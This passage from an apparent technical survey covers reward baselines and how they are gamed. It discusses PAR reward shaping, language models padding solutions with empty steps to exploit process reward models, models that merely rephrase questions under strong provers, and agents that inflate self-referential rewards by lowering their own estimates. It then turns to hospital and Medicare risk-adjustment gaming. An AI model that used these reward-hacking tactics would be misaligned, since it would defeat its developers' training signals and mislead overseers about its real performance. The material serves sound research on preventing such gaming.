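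PAR subtracts the reference score (centering) and limits the reward to a fixed range (bounding). Bounding reduces the gain from an exploit. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 points above the reference and padding raises this to 10. The padding adds 8 points to the raw score but only 0.12 to the bounded reward. Developers usually also penalize the model for drifting from its original version, and a gain of 0.12 may be too small to outweigh that penalty.

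Unlike centering, bounding can change which policy is best. For example, one policy might always score 2 points above the reference, while another matches the reference half the time and beats it by 5 points the other half. The second policy has the higher average margin, 2.5 points against 2, but with the sigmoid it earns an average reward of 0.75, against 0.88 for the first.

Centering alone does not change which answers are preferred, but when the reward also passes through a sigmoid, centering determines which part of the curve the model's answers fall on. If ordinary answers to a question score 6, raising the score to 8 adds only 0.002 to an uncentered sigmoid, because the curve is almost flat there. If the reference score of 6 is subtracted first, the same improvement adds 0.38.

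Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 examples. They then measured how often DeepSeek-V3 rated the trained model's answers above those of the model before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. A score of 50% means no change.

| Reward | How it treats the score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Leaves it as it is | 0.1% |
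| Standardized | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped | Limits it to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Subtracts a high reference score, then sets an upper limit but no lower one | 47.6% |
| Min-max | Rescales it to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | Subtracts reference scores and applies the sigmoid | 70.8% |

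Training on the unmodified reward ruined the model. In a similar run on another dataset, a user asked the model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it described Caribbean beaches at length without giving a price.

The standardized reward did no better, so centering on a running mean did not prevent gaming. Min-max scaling, however, came close to PAR without using reference answers. Capping the raw score at 5 also reduced gaming. The clipped reward failed completely even though it has limits, probably because those limits follow the running mean and so rise with the model's scores.

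Centering helped when combined with the sigmoid. An uncentered sigmoid performed substantially worse than PAR, even when PAR had only one reference answer. The comparison doesn't include a method that only subtracts a reference score, so it doesn't directly test Shen and colleagues' method.

PAR helped less with GRPO. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on the unmodified reward, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while its reward kept rising. With PAR, the reward and the win rate still diverged, but the win rate ended near 62%. Fu and colleagues suspect that PAR works mainly by stabilizing the value function, which GRPO doesn't have.

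GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is probably another reason. If a group has two answers that score 5 and 10 points above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 5 points to 0.007. But the standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so after the division their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as without the sigmoid.

### Scores for individual steps

A reward for the final answer gives a model little information about which parts of a long solution helped. Some developers therefore use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that models can game such scores by padding their solutions with unnecessary steps.

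Before training on mathematics problems, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct had an accuracy of 24.90%. Training with rewards for correct answers alone raised it to 30.58%. When the reward also included a score for every step, accuracy dropped to 11.16% after one pass through the training data. The model had learned to follow its solutions with many empty steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the process reward model could not reliably rate meaningless repetition as poor and could even give useless steps large rewards. In the one padded solution they show, the empty steps did score lower, between 0.12 and 0.20, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for five useful steps. But the low scores were still positive, so every additional step raised the solution's total reward, which reached 146.42. At 0.15 each, 32 empty steps earn about as much as the five useful ones.

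A suitable baseline would stop a model from gaining reward by adding empty steps, but the average score is a poor choice. Gao and colleagues tried standardizing the step scores, which only delayed the collapse. Accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five. A fixed penalty for each step, or an average over the length of the solution, could still give some repetitive solutions a higher reward than the correct one.

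Two other changes worked. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scored 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.12 gets −0.78, so an empty step gets at most zero. The second, *Delta*, gives each step its own score minus the next step's, and ignores the last step's score. These rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so they add up to the first step's score however long the solution is.

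With both changes, the model reached 31.44%. The changes prevented the damage, but the step scores added less than one percentage point to the result from rewarding correct answers alone.

A rule like Clip may create the opposite incentive, to write very few steps, because a step can lose reward but never gain any. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that researchers have seen both kinds of gaming. Some models add many correct but unnecessary steps, and others write extremely few, without getting more answers right.

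### Progress rewards and prover policies

Scores for correctness reward a true but useless step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed rewarding each step for how much it raises the chance of solving the problem. They measure this chance with a *prover policy*, a separate model that tries to finish the solution from a given point. The reward for taking step $a$ at point $s$ is

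$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, $V^{\mu}(s)$ is its chance of success before the step, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is its chance afterward. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 50% earns a reward of 0.2, and a mistaken step that then lowers it to 10% earns −0.4. To estimate these chances, Setlur and colleagues let the prover complete many partial solutions and trained a model to predict how often it would succeed. They added the resulting rewards to the usual reward for a correct answer.

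The prover has to differ from the model being trained. The learning algorithm already computes how much each step changes the model's own chance of success, so rewarding that change again adds no information.

A very strong prover causes trouble because it usually succeeds whatever the model has written so far. Suppose the model restates the question, and a strong prover has a 95% chance of solving the problem both before and after. If the developer rewards the prover's chance of success, $Q^{\mu}$, the restatement earns a reward of 0.95 because of the prover's ability. Setlur and colleagues tried this with strong provers, and the model learned only to rephrase questions.

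Subtracting the chance before the step removes this unearned credit, since 0.95 − 0.95 is zero. But a strong prover also gives useful steps a reward close to zero, because it would have succeeded without them. Suppose a step raises the model's own chance of success from 20% to 30%. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best would then succeed 76% of the time instead of 59%, so the step's reward is 0.17. With 32 attempts, the prover would succeed more than 99.9% of the time either way, and the reward is less than 0.001. A very weak prover also gives useful steps almost no reward, because it fails whatever the model has written.

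Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With suitable provers, accuracy was more than 7% higher than with rewards for the final answer alone, and the models needed about a sixth as much training data to reach a given accuracy. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, even though the models in training soon surpassed it.

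Prakash and Buvanesh had less success when they wrote their own version of the method for their network puzzle. They used two provers based on models that solved about 65% and 85% of the large networks. The stronger prover gave a nonzero reward to over half of the steps, and the weaker one to about half. Yet the model in training never solved a large network, and it often filled its output with repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model. Progress rewards did work on small networks, where the model already succeeded about 20% of the time. These results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle, but they suggest that a suitable prover is hard to find when the model cannot solve the task at all.

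Subtracting the earlier chance of success also doesn't give the full protection of potential-based shaping. The gains and losses would cancel if they were added up over a complete solution, as they do in potential-based shaping, but Setlur and colleagues' update credits each step only with the change that step causes. A step that raises the prover's chance of success by 0.2 keeps that credit even if the model's next step always undoes the gain.

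### Later limits on step rewards

Some later methods restrict when a step can earn a reward. *Posterior-GRPO*, which the 2025 survey describes, trains models to write code and rewards their reasoning only if the program runs successfully, so padding a failed attempt earns nothing. However, a model that passes by tampering with the tests could still earn the reward for its reasoning as well.

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, replace the trained process reward model with programs that apply fixed rules, such as checking whether an equation holds or whether a quotation appears in the cited source. The rewards for these checks total at most 1 per attempt, so the model cannot accumulate unlimited reward by adding steps. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a 4-billion-parameter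 model trained this way answered 60.18% correctly, compared with 57.73% after ordinary GRPO.

These rewards also let the model learn from a group in which every final answer is correct. The answers can still pass different numbers of checks, so their advantages need not all be zero. In the earlier example of eight attempts that all tamper with the tests, learning could restart if one of the checks detects tampering. But the method keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If four attempts have a check score of 0.99 and four have 1, their advantages become about −1 and +1, the same as for four wrong answers and four right ones.

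The cap doesn't rule out gaming either. Xu and colleagues exclude steps with nothing to check from the calculation, so that the model doesn't lose reward for them. A model might therefore raise its score by making fewer checkable claims, or by making only trivial ones that are sure to pass.

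## Agents rewarded for exceeding their own expectations

A reinforcement learning system with a value function already predicts its own future reward, so a designer can use that prediction as the baseline and reward the agent for exceeding it. This method needs no data on other agents or the difficulty of the task, but it makes the reward depend on an estimate that the agent changes whenever it learns.

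### The temporal-difference error

Suppose an agent in situation $s$ takes a step, receives a raw reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$. Before the step, it estimated its total future reward as $\hat V(s)$. Now it has received $r$ and estimates the rest as $\hat V(s')$, which it multiplies by the discount factor $\gamma$. The difference between the new estimate and the old one is the *temporal-difference error*:

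$$\delta = r+\gamma \hat V(s')-\hat V(s)$$

A small example comes from Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. An agent can stay in one place and earn 0 per step, or pay 1 to move to a second place, where it earns 2 for every step it stays. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the second place is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. The first is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, provided the agent moves. The errors depend on what the agent expected:

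| Estimates for the two places | Error from staying in the first place | Error from moving | Error from staying in the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (correct) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| −3 and −3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Most reinforcement learning systems with a value function compute this error to correct the estimate, adding a fraction of $\delta$ to $\hat V(s)$. Many also use it to adjust the policy, because when the estimates are correct, the average error after an action equals the action's advantage. Both uses still aim to maximize the total raw reward. A more radical design makes the error itself the reward, so the agent tries to maximize the sum of these errors.

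### Payout, good news, luck and pessimism

Daswani and Leike proposed defining an agent's happiness as its temporal-difference error, leaving aside whether the agent is conscious. They rejected raw reward as a definition because adding the same constant to every reward would make the agent happier without changing its choices.

They split the error into two parts. Writing $E$ for what the agent expected before the step,

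$$\delta=\big(r-E[r]\big)+\gamma\big(\hat V(s')-E[\hat V(s')]\big)$$

The first part, the *payout*, is the immediate reward compared with what the agent expected. The second, *good news*, is the change in its estimate of the reward still to come. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that the total is negative.

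An agent can exceed its own expectations through *luck* or *pessimism*. Suppose it scores the face value of a fair die, which averages 3.5, but expects only 2.5. If it rolls a six, its reward for exceeding that expectation is 3.5, of which 2.5 is luck (6 − 3.5) and 1 is pessimism (3.5 − 2.5). Over many rolls the luck averages out to zero, while the pessimism adds 1 per roll until the agent corrects its belief.

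An agent with correct expectations has an expected error of zero, because a situation's value is defined as the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, and the error is how far the actual sum differs from that average. This holds for every policy. Whether an agent repairs half its faults or one in twenty, its error averages zero if it predicts that rate correctly.

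The error still gives an agent a reason to improve, because an action better than its usual ones has a positive average error until the estimate rises to match. Daswani and Leike also show that an agent that knows the value of the best policy but follows a worse one has an expected error of zero or less. In the first row of the table, an agent that stays in the first place loses 0.5 at every step.

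Daswani and Leike note that an agent trying to maximize this quantity has no control over luck, so it can only increase the quantity by being pessimistic. If the agent fixes every estimate at the same number, below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward, the error is positive at every step. In the example the threshold is −2, and an agent with estimates of −3 earns 1.5 per step for staying where it is.

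Daswani and Leike object that such an agent would not act sensibly, since pessimism discourages exploration. It also may not end up with the largest errors. If the agent starts by expecting a small loss from moving, it never moves, and its error stays at 0. If it expects a small gain, it moves, has one error slightly below −1, and then has errors close to 2 that fade as it learns. They add that an agent that explicitly maximizes its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner, and suggest instead asking which environments would make a given algorithm happy.

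That answer mostly avoids the problem by definition. A designer can feed the errors of one estimate to a second learning algorithm as its reward, which gives the second algorithm an incentive to keep the first estimate low. A low estimate harms the agent's behavior when the agent also uses that estimate to choose its actions, but it doesn't have to otherwise. For example, with both estimates fixed at −3, the discounted errors total 3 if the agent stays in the first location and 4 if it moves. An agent that plans by those totals would move and still keep its low expectations.

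### Expected prediction error

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes the temporal-difference error as a way for an agent to choose its own goals. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of its future errors, which he calls *expected prediction error*. As long as the estimate is frozen, the sum telescopes and only the first estimate remains:

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\Big]=V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)$$

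Here $V$ is the true value of the agent's policy. In the two-place example with estimates of zero, the errors are −1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. Their discounted sum is −1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, the true value of 1 minus the estimate of 0. This is potential-based shaping with the agent's own estimate as the potential, so for a fixed goal the best policy stays the same.

Rewarding an agent for exceeding its own expectations can change which goal it chooses. Suppose the agent could gain 0.9 from one goal and already expects 0.9, while it could gain 0.5 from another and expects only 0.2. The first offers an expected prediction error of 0 and the second 0.3, so the agent pursues the second. Once it has learned to reach that goal, its estimate rises to 0.5, the expected error falls to 0, and it no longer has an incentive to pursue the goal. Gershman wants this "quenching" because an agent that maximizes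 ordinary value would keep returning to the nearest goal it can reach.

The sum telescopes only if the estimate is frozen, but quenching requires the estimate to change. Gershman's answer is that it may change slowly. If $\hat V_t$ is the estimate in use at step $t$, the exact sum is

$$V(s_0)-\hat V_0(s_0)-E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\big(\hat V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\hat V_t(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]$$

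The last term contains the revisions the agent makes to its estimate for each situation when it gets there. Upward revisions reduce the total and downward revisions increase it, so an agent that could influence its own learning would gain by delaying upward revisions.

### Low expectations and slow learning

Gershman argues that this objective is "hard to game by self-deception" because an agent that made everything rewarding would drive its prediction errors to zero, and one that inflated its errors by learning slowly would obtain less value.

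The first reason holds for a single increase. If the agent gives itself a reward of 1 in every situation, it gets positive errors at first, but its estimate soon rises to match. If the reward keeps rising, however, the error can stay positive. Suppose an agent that always stays in one situation raises its own reward by 0.01 at every step, with $\gamma=0.5$ and an estimate that moves by a tenth of each error. The estimate never catches up, and the error settles at 0.2. Gershman's main model rules this out, since a goal always gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, but an agent with more freedom to define its rewards could keep raising them.

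Neither reason covers the simplest trick, which is to lower the estimate directly. By the telescoping formula, each point it is lowered by adds a point to the total, even if the agent achieves nothing more. An agent that overestimates its prospects has a related incentive to avoid learning the truth, because the correction would appear as a negative error. Gershman uses this to explain some human behavior, such as the tendency of people at risk of Huntington's disease to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

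Slow learning is a disadvantage only while the agent still has something useful to learn. For example, an agent might already be in the second place, where staying is the best policy, but start with an estimate of 0 instead of 4. Each error raises the estimate by a fraction $\eta$ of the error, so the errors add up to $4/\eta$ as the estimate rises to 4. The total is 40 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 400 at 0.01, although the agent behaves identically. Discounting removes most of the advantage of learning slowly. With $\gamma=0.5$, the discounted totals are 3.81 and 3.98.

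Gershman also considers mixing the objective with ordinary value. If $m$ is the weight on ordinary value, the agent maximizes

$$mV+(1-m)(V-\hat V)=V-(1-m)\hat V$$

When the estimate is correct, this equals $mV$, so the agent still prefers valuable situations after it has nothing left to learn about them. The mixture also reduces the gain from self-deception. With $m=0.5$, lowering the estimate by 2 points gains 1 point, so the agent does it only if it loses less than 1 point of actual value by doing so. With $m=0.9$, the gain is 0.2. The incentive disappears only at $m=1$, which also removes the baseline. Gershman suggests that people may differ in $m$, and therefore in how prone they are to self-deception.

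A designer can remove some of these options by keeping the estimate where the agent cannot edit it and fixing the learning rate. The agent can then influence the estimate only through its results, for instance by performing badly for a while, which is the ratchet effect known from workplaces. Gershman says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, so these are weaknesses in the mathematics that no one has observed in a working system.

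### Simulations with expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, did simulate agents whose reward depends on their expectations. They gave each agent the reward

$$f=w_1r+w_2\big(r-Q(s,a)\big)+w_3(r-\rho)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, and $\rho$ is an *aspiration level*, a standard set by the designer. The middle term resembles the temporal-difference error but leaves out the value of the next situation. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of the three weights and many aspiration levels, and judged each by the raw reward the agents collected.

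The agents moved around a 7 by 7 grid with walls, poison worth −1 and sinkholes that were hard to leave. One square contained food worth 1 point per step. The table shows the average raw reward of the best agents of each type over 100 versions of each environment.

| Environment | Raw reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
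| The agent moves to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| As in the second row, on a 13-by-13 grid | Low | Low | 103 | 130 |

Most of the benefit came from the aspiration level, which encouraged exploration. All estimates started at zero, and the estimate for an empty square fell below zero once the agent visited it, because the reward of 0 was less than $\rho$. Unvisited squares then had higher estimates, so the agent tried them. With raw rewards, the estimates for visited and unvisited squares stayed equal until the agent found the food by chance.

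Expectations helped mainly when the food moved. In a simpler four-square version, the raw-reward agent's estimate for the food square climbed toward 100. The estimate reached 5 for the agent with an aspiration level and about 1 for the agent with both terms. After the food had gone, the agent with the highest estimate took longest to abandon the square. When the food stayed in place, expectations alone made little difference, since the gap between 1,322 and 1,447 is small compared with standard deviations of around 600.

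The aspiration level had to suit the environment. With an aspiration level of −0.1, the agent earns 0.1 for every empty square, and Dubey and colleagues expect that it would most likely never find the food. An aspiration level can also be too high later in an agent's life. In a simplified version of the large grid, the agent returned to the start each time it ate, and the start had acquired a strongly negative value. One agent therefore came to avoid the food, and from the square next to it learned a route of three steps instead of one. The expectation term prevented this, because a reward of 0 is better than expected when the agent expects less than 0. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through also prevented it.

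Aspiration levels lowered the agents' rewards by their own measure, whether or not they improved performance. In a task with ten nearly identical options, the aspiration level did not improve raw reward (4,786 against 4,792) and lowered the agent's own reward throughout. When the options' payoffs drifted constantly, the best scheme raised the aspiration level at every step. It earned 34,609 points of raw reward, compared with 32,220 without aspirations, while the agent's own reward kept falling. Using an aspiration level was also not the best way to explore in every setting. With ten stable and more distinct options, a standard algorithm that favors little-tried options scored 4,876, while the best agent with an aspiration level scored 4,796.

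Dubey and colleagues chose the weights and aspiration levels themselves, and they list the agents' lack of control over their reward function as a limitation. Their results suggest that an agent with that control would set its aspirations very low, because agents with very low aspirations received the most reward by their own measure, even though they performed poorly at finding food.

### Rewards for surprise

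When raw rewards are rare, designers sometimes reward an agent for the size of its prediction errors, whether positive or negative, so that it explores what it does not yet understand. The zero-expectation result then no longer protects against gaming. Suppose a coin toss pays 0 or 1 and the agent correctly expects 0.5. Its errors are −0.5 and 0.5, which average zero, but their size is always 0.5, so the agent can earn 0.5 per toss for as long as it keeps tossing the coin.

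*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) and *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) use such a reward only to train a separate exploration policy, while a second policy learns from the ordinary reward. The exploration reward changes whenever the second policy's value estimates do, so both methods also give the exploration network information about the current parameters of those estimates. Gershman objects that unsigned errors reward disappointment as much as success, so an agent may spend a long time in bad situations.

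Other designs reward the agent for errors in predicting what it will observe next. A television showing random static keeps rewarding such an agent, because no amount of watching makes the next picture predictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel, which slowed learning drastically. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) overstates this result by saying that the agent switches channels forever. In long runs, some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

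This can also happen in environments that aren't random. According to the 2018 study, a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can leave an agent with the same persistent errors. A curious agent therefore gains reward from a bad predictor, just as an agent that maximizes its temporal-difference error gains reward from a low value estimate.

One partial remedy is to predict only the features of the environment that the agent can affect. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails when the agent has a remote control for the TV, because its own actions then produce the noise.

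### Rewards for learning progress

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had earlier proposed rewarding prediction errors, suggested rewarding their decline instead. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on curiosity in language-model agents, calls this *learning progress*. An agent watching static earns no lasting reward this way, because its predictions of the static do not improve.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) shows that the two proposals differ only in the baseline they subtract from the current prediction error. The first subtracts zero, and the second subtracts the error that remains after one training update. Bhaskara and Wang's method subtracts an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate during training.

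They compared these rewards on a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same picture, while each square in the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how badly the agent's model predicted the fixed pictures.

| How the agent explored | Baseline | Average final error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 2.35 |
| Reward for prediction error | 0 | 7.11 |
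| Reward for learning progress | Error after one update | 2.94 |
| Reward for error above the estimated minimum | Learned by the critic | 1.86 |
| Reward for error above the true minimum | Supplied by the researchers | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for raw error soon spent almost all its time among the random pictures. The agent rewarded for learning progress did much better, but still worse than one that wandered at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this shortfall to the baseline, which depends on a single noisy observation. Another likely cause is that training on a random picture slightly improves the prediction of that picture, so the agent still earns a little reward from noise.

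Their critic also corrects its own mistakes. If it sets the baseline too low for a random square, the agent keeps returning to collect the extra reward. Each visit gives the critic another example of the error, and the baseline rises until the extra reward disappears. This works because exploiting the error produces the data needed to correct it, and because the agent can't control how the critic learns from that data. The experiment covers only one simple grid, on which random wandering already does fairly well.

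Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a steadier form of learning progress. They train a network to predict the error that the previous version of the model would have made, and subtract the current error from it. In a task with a simulated car, their agent visited 76.5% of the possible regions without noise and 67.0% when one action could replace its observations with random numbers. An agent that predicted only what it could affect fell from 90.9% without noise to 12.8% with it. But four of the six alternatives explored more than theirs without noise. With noise, the best alternative reached 61.0%, and its gap from their agent is within the variation between its five runs.

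An agent rewarded for learning progress can still earn the same reward twice. Bhaskara and Wang point out that Schmidhuber's rewards count only the change in the agent's latest prediction, so the agent loses nothing if the update makes its older predictions worse. It could forget part of the environment and be rewarded for learning it again, much as the simulated bicycle earned a reward on every circle. Subtracting any increase in error on everything the agent has seen would prevent this, but the agent would have to test its model on its whole history at every step. Bhaskara and Wang start from such a reward and replace it with their critic because the full calculation takes too much computation.

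## Baselines predicted from the difficulty of the case

Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more deaths, so a health authority that compares hospitals by their death rates needs to know how many deaths to expect at each one. In *risk adjustment*, statisticians estimate this number with a model, fitted to past cases, that predicts the result from recorded features such as a patient's age and diagnoses. The authority then judges each hospital on the difference or ratio between the actual and predicted results. The baseline therefore depends on records that the hospital usually writes itself.

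### Observed and expected deaths

Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients and the model gives each of them a 4% risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is 4. If 5 patients die, the *observed-to-expected ratio* is 5/4 = 1.25, and the hospital looks 25% worse than average. In general, if $D$ patients die and patient $i$ had a predicted risk of $p_i$, the ratio is

$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{D}{\sum_i p_i}$$

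Suppose the staff record an extra diagnosis for 40 of the patients, and the model doubles their predicted risk to 8%. The expected number of deaths rises to 60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.08 = 5.6, and the ratio falls to 5/5.6 = 0.89. The hospital now looks 11% better than average, although the same patients received the same care and the same five died. There are still 95 survivors, but the baseline drops from 96 to 94.4, so the residual rises from −1 to 0.6.

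Luck also affects the ratio. Even if every patient's risk really is 4%, an average hospital has five or more deaths in 37% of groups of 100 patients.

A hospital can exploit this kind of baseline by misdescribing its patients, choosing patients who are healthier than their records suggest, or looking for patients whose risk the model overestimates despite complete records.

### Recording more illness

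In December 1990, the New York health department began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, both raw and adjusted for patients' risk factors. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that hospitals had begun to record several risk factors much more often. This raised the number of expected deaths, which accounted for part of the improvement in New York's risk-adjusted death rate. Staff may simply have become more careful about recording real illnesses, so the change doesn't prove dishonesty.

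The same problem affects much larger sums in Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can choose traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or Medicare Advantage, which covers them through private insurers. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 55% of eligible people had chosen a private plan in 2025.

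Medicare pays the insurer a base rate for each member, multiplied by a risk score that predicts the member's costs relative to the average in traditional Medicare. The insurer gains when a member costs less than the payment, so it benefits from a high prediction. The score depends on age, sex and similar facts, and on the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. If the base rate is $12,000, for example, a diagnosis that raises the score from 1.0 to 1.2 brings in another $2,400, whether or not the insurer spends more on care.

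MedPAC uses the term *coding intensity* for the tendency of private plans to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same people. Some of this is fraud and some is more thorough record-keeping, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from the available data. Even accurate records can produce a baseline error, because Medicare fits its model to patients in traditional Medicare. If doctors there mostly record a disease when it is serious, the model's cost estimate for that disease reflects serious cases, and Medicare pays that amount for the mild cases that private plans also record.

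Geruso and Layton measured coding intensity using the average risk scores of whole counties, because sicker people might prefer either traditional Medicare or private plans, which would distort a direct comparison of the two. When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the health of the county's population stays about the same, so a rise in its average risk score points to a change in recording. *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of $2 billion* (2015), a UT Austin news release on their working paper, gives an estimated inflation of 6% to 16%, depending on the plan. The highest scores came from insurers owned by physicians, who have the most control over what goes into the record.

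### Choosing patients who are healthier than their records

A hospital can also improve its ratio without recording anything false. Suppose the model gives every patient with diabetes an 8% risk of dying in surgery. Half have a mild form and a true risk of 4%, and half have a severe form and a true risk of 12%. The prediction is right on average, but a surgeon who examines the patients can tell the two groups apart. A surgeon who accepts only the mild cases will have about 4 deaths per 100 patients instead of the expected 8, a ratio of 0.5. This is *selection on unrecorded features*, and it works the same way as picking software faults whose difficulty the predictor overestimates.

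Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons may avoid sick patients even when they have no information that the model lacks. If good and poor surgeons differ mainly in how well they treat the sickest patients, a poor surgeon can get results similar to a good surgeon's by operating on healthier patients. Results for sick patients may also vary more. A surgeon who fears being ranked at the bottom more than they value being ranked at the top then has a reason to avoid these patients, particularly if the ranking is based on few operations.

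Dranove and colleagues tested whether this happened after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing their results. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 and a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in these two states with the change elsewhere over the same period. They measured a patient's health mainly by hospital spending on that patient in the year before admission, which a surgeon could not raise by recording another diagnosis.

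They also needed a group of patients that hospitals could not select, and chose people admitted with a heart attack. Most bypass operations are planned, but heart attacks are emergencies, and patients almost always stay at the hospital where they first arrive. The table shows how average inflation-adjusted spending in the year before admission changed between 1990 and 1994.

| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
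|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

The health of heart attack patients changed by similar amounts everywhere, but bypass patients in the two states with published results were healthier than before. With statistical controls, the researchers estimated the relative decline in illness at 3.7% to 5.3%. Together with Green and Wintfeld's finding, this suggests that New York hospitals recorded more illness while operating on healthier people. However, the two studies cover different patients, and the spending figures combine New York with Pennsylvania.

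The change harmed the patients who were already ill. Among heart attack patients, the chance of a bypass operation within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13%, but the entire increase was among people who had not been in the hospital the year before. Patients who had been in the hospital that year were less likely to receive angioplasty, an alternative treatment that opens the artery from inside. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending increased for both groups.

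Dranove and colleagues found that the one-year death rate of bypass patients fell by about one percentage point, much as earlier studies of New York had found. They attribute the fall to a healthier mix of patients rather than better care, so the policy looked like a success when measured only among patients who had the operation.

Not everyone agrees that sick patients lost access. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* summarizes a study by Peterson and colleagues in which the share of elderly New Yorkers who went to another state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, while surgical outcomes improved faster than the national average. If New York surgeons had been turning away many patients who then had surgery in another state, that share should have risen. But the share doesn't count patients who never had the operation, whom the heart attack comparison can detect.

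One benefit of publishing the results was that the sickest patients became more likely to receive treatment at teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues say the long-run effects could be better. When they used only the three neighboring states for comparison, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

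In Medicare Advantage, selection now costs more than coding. MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on private-plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion to selection and $22 billion to coding, partly offset by $3 billion from other differences. Selection can occur even if insurers reject no one, because people who rarely see a doctor, for reasons unrelated to their health, may be more willing to accept a private plan's limits on which doctors they can use.

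These figures are disputed. Becker's reports, in *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, that MedPAC's methods have been criticized and that the heads of the agency that runs Medicare have released different estimates of coding. MedPAC defends its figures partly with a plausibility check. Taken at face value, insurers' bids for 2026 imply that they can provide medical care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. After MedPAC allows for selection and coding, the saving is 18%, closer to the 12% to 16% in three recent studies. But two of those studies used small, unrepresentative samples, and the third left out some types of spending. The check therefore makes it plausible that selection and coding have a large effect, but it doesn't establish the exact size.

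### Poor predictions from complete records

A model can also misjudge the effects of features it includes. Suppose it predicts a 4% risk for an otherwise healthy patient and adds 4 points for diabetes and 4 for heart failure. It then predicts 12% for a patient with both. If the true risk is 9%, a hospital of average skill that attracts these patients will have an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.75 for them. An analyst could find the error from the records alone by fitting a more flexible model, and the hospital could then advertise a clinic for people with both conditions.

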